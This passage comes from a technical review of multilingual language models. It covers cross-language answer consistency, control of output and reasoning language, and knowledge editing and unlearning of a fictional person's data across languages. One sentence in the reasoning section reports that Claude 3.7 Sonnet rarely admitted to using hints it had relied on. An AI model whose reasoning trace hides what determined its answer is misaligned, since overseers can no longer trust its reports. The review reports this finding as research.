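DCO raised consistency by at least 6 points in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training setup. Some of this gain is expected, because DCO trains the model to rank candidates alike, which is what RankC measures. The accuracy results are more convincing, with gains in 17 of the 18 combinations, including 13 to 20 points on BMLAMA with joint training. Three of the five researchers also helped develop DCO, but von Rad and colleagues, who did not, also found that it gave the largest consistency gains on their own test.

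INCLINE lowered both consistency and accuracy on BMLAMA in all three models and had almost no effect on the other two benchmarks. The original paper had reported gains. Qi and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings and to the sentences used to fit the matrices, so other settings might work better. Even so, the method is hard to recommend if it needs such careful tuning for each language.

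MAPO gave the best result for Qwen2.5 on BMLAMA but did badly on questions with lettered options. When Qi and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 on English and one other language at a time, accuracy fell by 11 points on MMMLU and 13 on XCSQA. They think this happened because a letter, unlike the name of a town, has no meaning the model can connect across languages.

CALM's problem was that only 39% to 60% of the answers it chose by vote were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues had better results with three to six languages, most of them well represented in training text, whereas this test compared answers in up to 17.

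### Answers without a list of options

Von Rad and colleagues trained two models on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions, then tested them on KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself, as it does when most people ask a chatbot a question. The models were OLMo-2-7B, which learned mostly from English text, and Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from a more multilingual mixture. The researchers also tried standard supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers and CM-Align, which, like MAPO, uses English as the reference.

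| Method | All 12 languages right, OLMo | All 12 languages right, Qwen | Written answers, OLMo | Written answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.7% | 5.3% | 24.6% | 47.7% |
| Fine-tuning | +0.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +5.6 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.5 | +6.3 | −0.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +2.4 | +8.4 | +9.4 |

The columns for written answers cover the languages used in training. DCO was the best method for multiple-choice consistency, but it didn't improve Qwen's written answers and improved OLMo's only moderately. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that DCO mainly shifts probability among answers the model can already reach, which doesn't help much when the model has no list to choose from.

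GRPO improved Qwen's written answers the most, including by 8.2 points in ten languages left out of the GRPO training. Part of this gain may come from learning to write names in the right language. In Spanish, OLMo's middle and later layers favored "London" over "Londres" before training, and "Londres" over "London" after GRPO. A Spanish speaker benefits either way, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model can recall more facts.

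DCO's goal of consistency across languages may still be achievable for written answers. In a small experiment with English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues rewarded consistency while the model generated its own solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between the problems it solved in the two languages rose from 84.7% to 86.9%.

Von Rad and colleagues also tried training the models on translated TED talks before applying the other methods. This lowered Qwen's score on written answers by 9 points in the languages used in training and by 12 in the others. Starting with more translated text can therefore make a model that is already multilingual perform worse.

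### When the languages agree on a mistake

Training for consistency can spread errors as well as facts. OLMo gave the same wrong answer in all 12 languages to 1.5% of the PolyFact questions before DCO and to 4.1% afterward. In Qwen, the figure rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Unanimous correct answers increased even more, so the share of unanimous answers that were right rose from 53% to 61% in OLMo and from 76% to 80% in Qwen. But someone who checks answers by comparing languages would miss more errors after DCO, because some mistakes that used to show up as disagreements had become unanimous.

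In an extreme case, Qi and colleagues fitted INCLINE to BMLAMA questions and tested Aya on MMMLU. Consistency rose by 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model had begun to choose the same letter nearly every time.

### Gains that stay in the training format

Training on one kind of question may not help with another. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on BMLAMA, which uses named candidates, barely changed the results on MMMLU, which uses lettered options. DCO training on XCSQA, which also uses lettered options, raised consistency on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points, but training on MMMLU itself raised it more.

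Liu and colleagues had found what looks like much broader transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 economics questions from MMMLU, and its consistency rose by about 11 points on other subjects in the exam, including anatomy and college mathematics. The two findings are compatible if the gains depend more on the questions' format than on their subject. A developer who wants better chat answers should therefore train and test on chat answers, because a good result on a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence that chat answers have improved.

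### Questions whose answers should differ

Training a model to give the same answers in every language might make it apply one country's customs to another, for example by advising tourists in Japan to tip. Qi and colleagues looked for this effect in models they had trained on ordinary factual, academic and common-sense questions.

DCO had little effect on accuracy on GeoMLAMA, which provides lists of answers. The largest reported drop was 2.6 points, and several models improved. On questions whose answers should differ between English and Chinese, DCO training changed Qwen2.5's accuracy by half a point or less, but there were only 100 such questions, so the test could have missed a modest effect. INCLINE, when fitted to BMLAMA, lowered GeoMLAMA accuracy much more, by 11 to 15 points. It had also lowered accuracy on ordinary facts, so this looks more like general damage than a loss of cultural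 differences.

Training may not have affected the answers to culture-dependent questions because these questions differ from the ones used in training. A simple classifier could separate them from other GeoMLAMA questions using either the models' internal activity or the wording alone. The classifier may have relied on particular words or names, so this doesn't show that the models recognize a question as cultural.

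Results were more concerning on BLEnD, which requires written answers about everyday life. After DCO training, accuracy in languages other than English fell in six of nine cases. Most drops were about half a point or less, but Gemma lost 2.2 points after training on BMLAMA and 4.3 after training on XCSQA. Qi and colleagues did not include a matching set of written questions about ordinary facts, so it is unclear whether Gemma lost cultural knowledge or got worse at writing short answers.

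These experiments measure only side effects, because none of the training sets was designed around culture-dependent questions. If a developer included the tipping question, DCO would directly push the English and Japanese answers toward each other. The developer should remove such questions from the training set or name the country in each one, and then test the model on questions about each place where it will be used.

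### Which method to use

When a developer can't access a commercial model's parameters, adding the English name is the easiest thing to try. If that isn't enough, the developer can compare direct answers with translated ones on about 100 questions from the intended subject. Translation may well work better for physics and direct answers for local history, and an application can use both.

DCO is the best-supported choice when the model has to pick from a fixed list, such as the departments to which a hospital might refer a patient. It needs the same questions and options in each language, but not the correct answers. If correct answers are available, training with DPO on those answers and then with DCO gave the highest consistency in four of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested. When the model is much stronger in one language of a pair, as with English and Swahili, the developer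 should set the exponents to protect the stronger language.

For written answers, the best method seems to depend on the model's pretraining. Using English as the reference worked best for OLMo, and GRPO with pooled rewards worked best for Qwen. This comparison covered only two 7-billion-parameter models, so developers with larger models may want to try both methods on a small scale. CM-Align also lowered Qwen's scores on a harder multilingual exam by 2 to 3 points, so it is worth testing general knowledge before and after training.

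CALM may be useful for a few well-supported languages when none of them is clearly the most reliable. If the model doesn't know a fact in any language, none of these methods can supply it, and the developer has to give the model a document that contains it.

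## Controlling the language in which a model answers and reasons

A model can get Casals's birthplace right and still fail a Korean user by answering in English. It may also start in Korean and switch to Chinese halfway, or give a Korean answer after several pages of English reasoning that the user can't check. Even an answer entirely in Korean may follow English sentence patterns that Korean speakers wouldn't use.

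### Counting answers in the wrong language

A model shows language confusion when it answers in a language the user didn't ask for or switches languages partway through. In 2024, Kelly Marchisio and colleagues published the first widely used test for this, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In some prompts the user writes in the language they want, and in others they write in English and ask for an answer in another language. A program identifies the language of each line, and the line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language.

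*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) cites an 88% pass rate on that benchmark for GPT-4o when the requested language was Portuguese, so about one answer in eight had at least one line in another language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the same measure to models that receive four worked examples in the prompt. It argues that language confusion matters more than task performance, because the user may not understand the answer at all.

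The pass rate depends on the length of the answers. If each line independently has a 1% chance of being in the wrong language, a two-line answer passes 98% of the time and a 20-line answer only 82%. Two models' pass rates are therefore comparable only if their answers are similar in length. The program that identifies the language also makes mistakes, especially with short lines and closely related languages. "El Vendrell" looks the same in English and Swahili, and a poor classifier could easily miss that Aya Expanse was answering Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz.

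A line-by-line check can also miss a single foreign word. In languages with their own script, counting characters from other scripts can find it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) counted them in a translation test and found stray Latin letters in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 2.27% of Qwen's answers and none of Claude's. These models are no longer current, but even a rate of 0.35% would mean 350 faulty answers a day for a service that gives 100,000. Counting characters can't find an English word in a Swahili sentence, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

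### Instructions, examples and limits on tokens

The easiest way to control the language of an answer is to name it in the prompt, preferably in that language. PaLM translated into the right language far more often after "Français:" than after "French:". An instruction isn't always enough, though. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models reasoning problems in 11 languages and told them to answer in the language of the question. Qwen2.5-7B used the wrong language in 11.4% of its answers before it was post-trained as an assistant and in 1.4% afterward. A version specialized in mathematics did so in 22.6%.

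Examples of answers in the right language also help, though Marchisio and colleagues found that they reduced language confusion without eliminating it. The examples lengthen every prompt, and a developer needs good ones in each language. The same researchers found more confusion at high temperatures, which make the model choose improbable tokens more often, so a lower temperature is worth trying first.

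A developer who controls how tokens are chosen can also exclude or favor tokens by language. For a Korean answer, a program could exclude every token in Latin letters, but that would also rule out "DNA", web addresses and computer code. A milder method adds a bonus $b$ to the score of each token in the desired language, which multiplies its odds by $e^b$. If a Korean word has a probability of 40% and an English one 60%, a bonus of 1 raises the Korean word to 64%. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) proposes this kind of boosting to reduce language confusion without further training. *Language Confusion Gate* instead adds a small component, trained on the model's own predictions, that determines when to restrict the choice of tokens.

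### Training a model to stay in one language

Post-training can make a model more likely to use the right language. Marchisio and colleagues got partial improvements from fine-tuning on multilingual examples and from preference training. *TLPO* (2026) applies training to individual tokens, which suits a problem that may affect only a few words of an otherwise good answer. Post-training can also cause language confusion. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that Qwen2 began to give most of its answers in Chinese after researchers used only English text to make it forget certain facts.

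In reinforcement learning, the developer can reward the language directly. Yang and colleagues did so in GRPO training, with the reward

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{format}}+\lambda_3R_{\text{lang}}$$

The three terms reward a correct result, the required layout and the right language, and the constants $\lambda$ set their weights. Training on 1,000 English problems lowered the share of answers in the wrong language from 11.4% to 3.1% in the base model and from 22.6% to 9.5% in the mathematics model. The benefit therefore carried over to languages absent from the training data, although the language term may not account for all of it.

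Adding a second language to the training data worked better than adding more English. On a set of mathematics problems, the assistant model trained on English alone used the wrong language 0.49% of the time and got 54.2% of the answers right across the 11 languages. When Yang and colleagues added Russian versions of the same 1,000 training problems, the model used the wrong language 0.20% of the time and got 57.9% right. When they added 1,000 more English problems instead, the figures were 0.58% and 55.8%.

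### Changing the output language from inside

A developer with access to the parameters can also steer the language while the model runs. Harrasse and colleagues did this with their small five-language models, in which language-specific features are concentrated in the early and late layers. A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. To switch languages, the researchers set the first language's features to zero and added the second language's features at the strengths measured on a translation of the prompt.

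After a switch to French, we would expect a model to complete "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" with "saisons" instead of "seasons". In such tests, the word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of candidates, but it usually reached first place only when the researchers changed more features or tried several strengths of the change. This is good evidence that these features help determine the output language, although predicting one word is much easier than keeping a long answer in French.

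A simpler technique uses one vector per pair of languages. The developer averages the model's internal vectors over many Korean sentences and over their English translations, and adds the difference to the vector $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{Korean}}-\mu_{\text{English}})$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, which steers with language vectors, reports less language confusion in every setting tested, with little loss of task performance.

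The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends weak steering at layer 5 in a Llama model and layer 18 in a Qwen model. The most striking effects were at layers 16 and 24 respectively, but steering there often produced broken text instead of a coherent answer. Text that only repeats "und" would still count as 100% German, so developers need to measure repetition and check that the meaning has survived, as well as measuring the share of text in the right language. Random vectors of the same kind generally didn't switch the language, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

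Developers also steer models toward concepts such as honesty, which might disturb the output language. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts from stories in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. Each pair of stories was in one language, so differences between languages should largely cancel out. Vectors made without one of the languages still detected their concepts in that language. But the strongest steering added a vector half as long as the model's typical internal vector. The researchers scored the results for the concept, relevance and fluency, and did not score language separately. Anyone who steers a multilingual model toward a concept should run the language tests again afterward.

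### Reasoning in a language the user can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is often in English even when the question and answer are in another language, because training that rewards only correct answers can push the reasoning toward the language that dominated pretraining. Turning reasoning off to avoid this would be a poor solution. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested open models on school mathematics in 15 languages and found that reasoning raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages.

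A trace can help catch mistakes only if the person checking it can read it, so the best language depends on the reader. The nurse who reads only English is better off with an English trace, even for a Swahili answer, while a Swahili-speaking clinician may need a Swahili one. Translating the English trace is a possible compromise, though the translation can hide errors. A readable trace may also leave out what determined the answer. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it.

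Forcing a model to reason in the user's language can be costly. In 2025, Jirui Qi and colleagues reported accuracy losses of up to double digits. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, examined whether more training in those languages would reduce the loss. They trained nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and other puzzles that a program generated and checked. Each model had separate training runs in 11 languages and one run in all of them together. Some runs rewarded reasoning in English and others rewarded reasoning in the language of the puzzle. The reward was

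$$R=c\left(1+\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12 l\right)$$

where $c$, $f$ and $l$ are each 1 or 0, for a correct answer, the right format and the right reasoning language. A correct answer to a Swahili puzzle, in the right format, earns 2 points with Swahili reasoning and 1.5 with English reasoning if the run rewards Swahili. A wrong answer earns nothing in any language, so the model can't profit from fluent Swahili nonsense.

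This method can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's original traces used it, which ruled out many combinations. After training with the reward, 95% of traces were in the training language when the puzzles were also in that language. But when models trained in one language received puzzles in another, they used the training language for 51% of their traces and the language of the puzzle for only 35%. A model trained to reason in German might therefore reason in German for a Korean user. Models trained in all 11 languages consistently followed the language of the puzzle, even in languages they had not seen in this training.

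Reasoning in English was still more accurate, but by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. In the smallest Gemma model, it reached 10 points or more on easy mathematics, particularly in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. For a well-supported language, losing a few points may be acceptable if a qualified reader can then check the trace. In Swahili the loss may be too large, and the developer should measure it on the intended task.

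### Which language to train on

The language of the training puzzles can be chosen separately from the language of the reasoning. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. All these runs rewarded the model for reasoning in English.

| Language of the test | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Best other language | Trained on all 11 |
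|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 23.1 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 20.7 |

Most of the improvement carried over between languages, but English was often not the best language to train on, and for Swahili it was the worst of the ten alternatives. Training puzzles in the user's own language are usually the best choice where they exist, and they matter most for low-resource languages.

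These gains can come with large losses on other tasks. On difficult mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the three Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained lost an average of 12 to 16 points in the training language and 14 to 21 in other languages. Their results on easy mathematics improved slightly. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided the loss, while training on all 11 languages did so less reliably. Training in Swahili or Telugu also sharply lowered the same models' scores on unfamiliar puzzles with English content. Leaving English out of the training is therefore risky, even though English may not bring the largest gains. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting only once and used the same training recipe throughout, so some of these losses may be avoidable.

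### English constructions in other languages

A language classifier would accept "Je joue le violoncelle" as French, so it can't catch literal translations from English. Nakai and colleagues, who tested whether models prefer such sentences to natural ones like "Je joue du violoncelle", corrected the probabilities for length and for how common the words are:

$$\text{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log p(S)-\log p_{\text{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

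Here $p(S)$ is the model's probability for the sentence, $p_{\text{uni}}(S)$ is the product of the general frequencies of its tokens, and $|S|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose both French sentences have five tokens. If the natural one has a log probability of −18 and a frequency term of −34, it scores 3.2. If the literal one has −17 and −32.5, it scores 3.1. The model gives the literal sentence a higher probability only because "le" is a more common word than "du", and the natural sentence has the higher score after correcting for word frequency.

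The researchers also wrote English sentences containing the opposite mistake, such as "I play of the cello". Models generally rejected these more reliably than they rejected English constructions in German ("Das Wasser fühlt kalt") or Swedish ("Jag gjorde sängen", for making a bed). Models with more training in a particular language did better in it than in other non-English languages. Model size made little difference, so a developer can't count on a larger model to solve the problem.

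These results don't show how often an assistant writes such sentences. Nakai and colleagues looked first at constructions that one multilingual model often got wrong, which probably made the test harder than ordinary text. They also measured preferences between isolated sentences, and a single native speaker did most of the judging in each language.

### Testing a deployed assistant

For each language, the developer can start with about 300 realistic prompts, using the same instructions and settings as the deployed assistant. Some prompts should mix languages, for example asking a Korean question about an English document or switching from English to Korean mid-conversation. A program then checks the language of every line and, where possible, every character, ignoring names, code and quotations. A fluent reader should review the answers it flags and a sample of the rest. If none of the 300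 answers is in the wrong language, the true rate of wrong-language answers could still be as high as 1%.

The developer should record the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the answer, and compare accuracy on the same questions when the model reasons in English and when it reasons in the user's language. Two native speakers can then read about 50 answers and mark sentences that sound translated. The developer should repeat these checks after changing the model, prompt or temperature, and after any steering or further training. The repeated checks should also include difficult English questions, to catch losses outside the language the developer wanted to improve.

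## Changing or removing a fact in every language

Suppose a model says that a court convicted Mira Solvak, a surveyor in Hamburg, of fraud. In fact, she was only a witness at the trial. The model also gives her home address to anyone who asks. People may ask about her in German, English, Turkish or Russian. She wants the developer to correct the claim and remove the address. EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many circumstances, to have their data erased.

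The surest way to remove the address would be to delete every document that contains it and pretrain the model again, but that is far too expensive for one request. The cheaper options are knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a trained model without fully retraining it, and unlearning, which stops a model from giving chosen information while keeping the rest. Editing suits the false claim because a true statement can replace it, while unlearning suits the address.

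### Changing the weights

The best-known editing method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats some of the model's middle layers as a kind of lookup table. At the end of a name such as "Solvak", part of each of these layers produces a key vector $k$. A matrix $W$ turns this key into the vector $Wk$, which gives later layers information about the person. To find which layers matter, Meng and colleagues disrupted the name in a prompt, restored the model's original activity piece by piece, and recorded which pieces brought back the right answer.

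To correct the claim about Solvak, the developer computes the key $k_*$ for her name and searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model say "witness". ROME then replaces $W$ with

$$W'=W+(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where the matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. With the new matrix, $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, but the size of the move is multiplied by

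$$s=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The value of $s$ is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated names. In Turkish the name has the same letters, perhaps with a suffix ("Solvak'ın"), so its key may be similar enough for most of the edit to apply. In Russian the name is "Солвак", which shares no tokens with the Latin spelling. If its key gives an $s$ of 0.1, only a tenth of the edit applies, and the model will probably repeat the false claim in Russian.

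The available tests fit this account. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Himanshu Beniwal and colleagues (2024) edited facts in one language and asked about them in another. Existing editing methods worked least well when the two languages used different scripts.

The developer could make a separate edit for each language, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change thousands of facts at once. But when Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) made long series of edits with each method, the models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a search for the right layer locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

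### Keeping the correction outside the model

The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and store the correction separately. In SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, a classifier checks whether a question concerns a stored correction. If it does, a second, smaller model answers in place of the main one. A simpler design retrieves the correction and adds it to the prompt. Weixuan Wang and colleagues (2024) built a version for 12 languages. It searches a multilingual store for the correction that best matches the user's question.

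The search must then find the entry about Solvak from a Russian question, and the model must use that entry in its Russian answer. In *BMIKE-53* (2025), Ercong Nie and colleagues tested this last step in 53 languages. Larger models did better, as did models given suitable examples of how to apply a correction. Models did worse in languages with non-Latin scripts, partly because they answered in the wrong language. Training can also help with this step. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), Yuchen Wu and colleagues trained models to carry corrections from one language into others and reported an average improvement of about 8% on two multilingual tests.

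To correct a false claim on a service the developer runs, I would try retrieval first, because anyone can read the stored entry and delete it if it is wrong. Retrieval offers no protection once the weights are public, since people who download the model don't get the store. It also leaves the address in the weights, although a stored instruction can tell the model to withhold it.

### Four tests of an edit

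An edit should pass four tests, whichever method produced it:

- It works. Asked whether a court convicted Solvak of fraud, the model says that she was a witness.
- It survives rewording. The model gives the same account when the question is "What part did Solvak play in the trial?"
- It holds in other languages, including those that spell her name differently.
- It leaves other facts alone. The model still knows that Solvak is a surveyor, and it still names the person whom the court did convict.

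Researchers have to test rewording and language together, because an edit may still work when the question is reworded in English but fail with one of the Russian wordings. Four wordings in ten languages make 40 questions for a single fact, not counting any questions about other people.

A model that answers correctly about the trial may still be wrong about what follows from it, such as whether Solvak has a criminal record. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested such consequences in English and found that editing methods often failed to change them. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, which is another argument for retrieval.

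### Training a model to forget

For unlearning, the developer prepares a forget set $F$, such as questions about Solvak's address with the answers the model now gives, and a retain set $R$ of questions it should continue to answer. Training then lowers

$$L=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(q,a)\in F}\log p(a\mid q)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|R|}\sum_{(q,a)\in R}\log p(a\mid q)$$

where $p(a\mid q)$ is the model's probability for answer $a$ to question $q$. The first term falls as the address becomes less probable. Training on this term alone is called gradient ascent, because it increases the loss that ordinary training reduces. The second term protects the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers call the combination gradient difference.

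The first term has no lower limit. When the probability of the address drops from 80% to 1%, its logarithm drops from −0.2 to −4.6. At one in a billion it is −20.7, so training continues to push long after anyone would get the address, and this can damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the first term with the average over $F$ of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

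where $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta=1$, this starts at 1.39 and is already down to 0.02 when the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, so there is little left to gain by pushing further. Another option is DPO, the preference method that developers also use to make answers consistent, with "I don't know" as the chosen answer and the address as the rejected one.

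Most multilingual experiments use translations of TOFU, an English benchmark from 2024 with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers first teach a model about all the authors, so they know which languages it learned each fact in. They then make it forget a few of the authors.

### How forgetting differs by language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, extended TOFU from English to Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's fictional authors in one language, used DPO to make it forget two of them in one language, and tested it in all five languages. A program scored how often the model's answers matched the correct ones in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

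The table shows their results for questions in the language the model had learned the facts in. The last five columns give the change in score after unlearning in each language.

| Facts learned in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
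| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well when it was done in the language the model had learned the facts in. In 17 of the 20 combinations where the two languages differed, the score fell by less than 20 points, if at all. If the model had learned Solvak's address from Russian pages and the developer unlearned it only in English, the model would still give the address in answer to most Russian questions.

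Sharing a script seems to matter more here than belonging to the same language family. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points and the Russian score by only 10, although Russian is related to English and Turkish isn't. Xiang and colleagues argue that unlearning in languages with more pretraining text, such as English and Chinese, causes more forgetting in other languages. The table supports this for English, but unlearning in Chinese had less effect than unlearning in German on facts learned in English, Russian and Turkish.

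In the Turkish row, the model scored only 11 before unlearning when asked about those facts in English, yet English unlearning still removed more than half of the Turkish score. So when a model scores low in a language, questions in that language may still reach the fact, and the model may just be unable to express the answer. Xiang and colleagues taught a model the facts in English and asked about them in German. It scored 61 points higher when told to answer in English than when it answered in German. Anyone testing whether Solvak's address is gone should therefore also ask in one language and request the answer in another.

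### Facts learned in many languages

A well-documented fact usually appears in several languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation by training Aya Expanse 8B on TOFU's profiles of fictitious authors in ten languages, then making it unlearn two of those authors in one language at a time. The forgetting was mostly limited to the language used for unlearning, and three different unlearning methods gave similar results.

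There were exceptions, and the effect depended on the direction. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the Russian answers to 0.38 of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced that of the English answers further, to 0.20. This seems inconsistent with the idea that forgetting spreads mainly from languages with the most text. Similarity in sentence structure was the best predictor of the spread, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for at most 16% of the variation, so a developer can't use it to decide which languages to skip.

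One of the invented authors had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model named a different, made-up award when asked in English, but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. After unlearning in French, the French reply broke down into repeated syllables. A test that only checks whether the original answer is gone counts the made-up award as a success, but for a real person it would be a new false claim. That is a good reason to train the model toward "I don't know" when the subject is someone like Solvak.

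Damage can also appear in languages that nobody meant to change. Farashah and colleagues measured how well the model predicted ordinary text before and after unlearning. Unlearning in French harmed predictions most in Indonesian, and unlearning in Hindi harmed them most in Farsi.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found much greater damage when they removed 20 authors instead of two. Gradient difference in English lowered Llama 3's general score from 0.62 to 0.59 in English but from 0.59 to 0.05 in Spanish, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the damage in Spanish.

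Their own method, UNLEARN, did better. It finds directions in the model's weights that change with training on the forget set but not with training on unrelated tasks, then removes them. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.51 in Spanish. The method met their threshold for successful forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in its usual script. Unlearning in several languages together also improved the results in every language left out. UNLEARN's better results need independent confirmation, since Lizzo and Heck developed the method and cite their own patent application for it.

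Removing only the directions that all the languages shared made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing those specific to one language made it forget them mainly in that language. This suggests that some of what a model stores about a fact is shared across its languages, even when its answers in those languages differ.

### When the model answers in another language

The October 2025 study *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* shows how a failed removal can look perfect. The researchers taught Qwen2 personal details about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then used gradient difference to remove some of the people in English only. A program compared the model's answers word for word with the correct ones. For the people the model was supposed to forget, the score was 0% in English, German, Russian and Korean, because the model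 was answering in Chinese.

English-only unlearning penalizes the English words of an answer, so a model that connects its languages well can give the same answer in another language without penalty. A word-for-word comparison counts this as forgetting. When ChatGPT judged the answers by meaning instead, 43% were still correct in English, 43% in German, 36% in Russian and 64% in Korean.

In every language except Chinese, the word-for-word measure also made the model seem to have forgotten nearly everything about the people in the retain set, whom it was supposed to remember. That result should have raised doubts, and when answers were judged by meaning, the model still got at least 90% of those questions right. A developer who sees scores collapse on both the facts to remove and the facts to keep should read some of the answers before reporting a successful removal.

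The remaining 36% to 64% overstates what the model remembered, because some questions had few possible answers, such as two genders, three religions and three levels of education. Guessing at random from the lists of possible values would get about 20% right. The test was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with only 14 forget questions per language, in which case one answer would change a score by 7 points.

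Unlearning in all five languages cut the average share of text in the wrong language from 79% to 0.4%. But the developer has to know which languages the model learned the information in, and nobody knows this for most real facts.

### Forgotten in one language, available in another

Even unlearning in every training language can leave gaps that per-language scores don't show. Suppose a model still answers 20 of 100 supposedly forgotten questions in German and 20 in Turkish. A user who knows both languages can recover 20 facts if the two sets of questions are the same, but 40 if they don't overlap.

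Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore count how many facts that are gone in language $A$ are still available in language $B$:

$$\text{persistence}(A,B)=\frac{\text{facts forgotten in }A\text{ but answered in }B}{\text{facts forgotten in }A}$$

Researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) in the same languages to make it forget some of those people. When they removed 1% of the people, an average of 15% of the facts forgotten in one language were still available in another. This rose to 37% when they removed 3%, and was 31% when they removed 5%. So a method that works for a single request like Solvak's may work less well when a developer has to handle many requests at once.

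Failure to get an answer in English is better evidence that a fact has been removed than failure in Hebrew. In the 3% test, on average, 17% of the facts forgotten in English were still available in another language, compared with 44% of those forgotten in Hebrew. This is probably because a fact tends to disappear last in the model's strongest language. Even so, 17% is far too high for facts such as home addresses.

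The researchers didn't use Afrikaans or Spanish to teach the model the facts or to make it unlearn them. Persistence in these two languages was only 10% to 15%, but the model probably knew fewer of the facts in them to begin with. The low figure therefore doesn't show that removal works better in languages the developer leaves out.

### Choosing which layers to change

Most unlearning methods adjust all of a model's layers. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried changing only one. They used school chemistry questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and questions on history and law as the retain set. After training Llama 3.1 8B on both subjects, they applied unlearning to chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested the model in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

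| Layer changed | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 63% | 1% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 77% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 79% | 56% |
| 30 | 86% | 69% | 84% | 58% |

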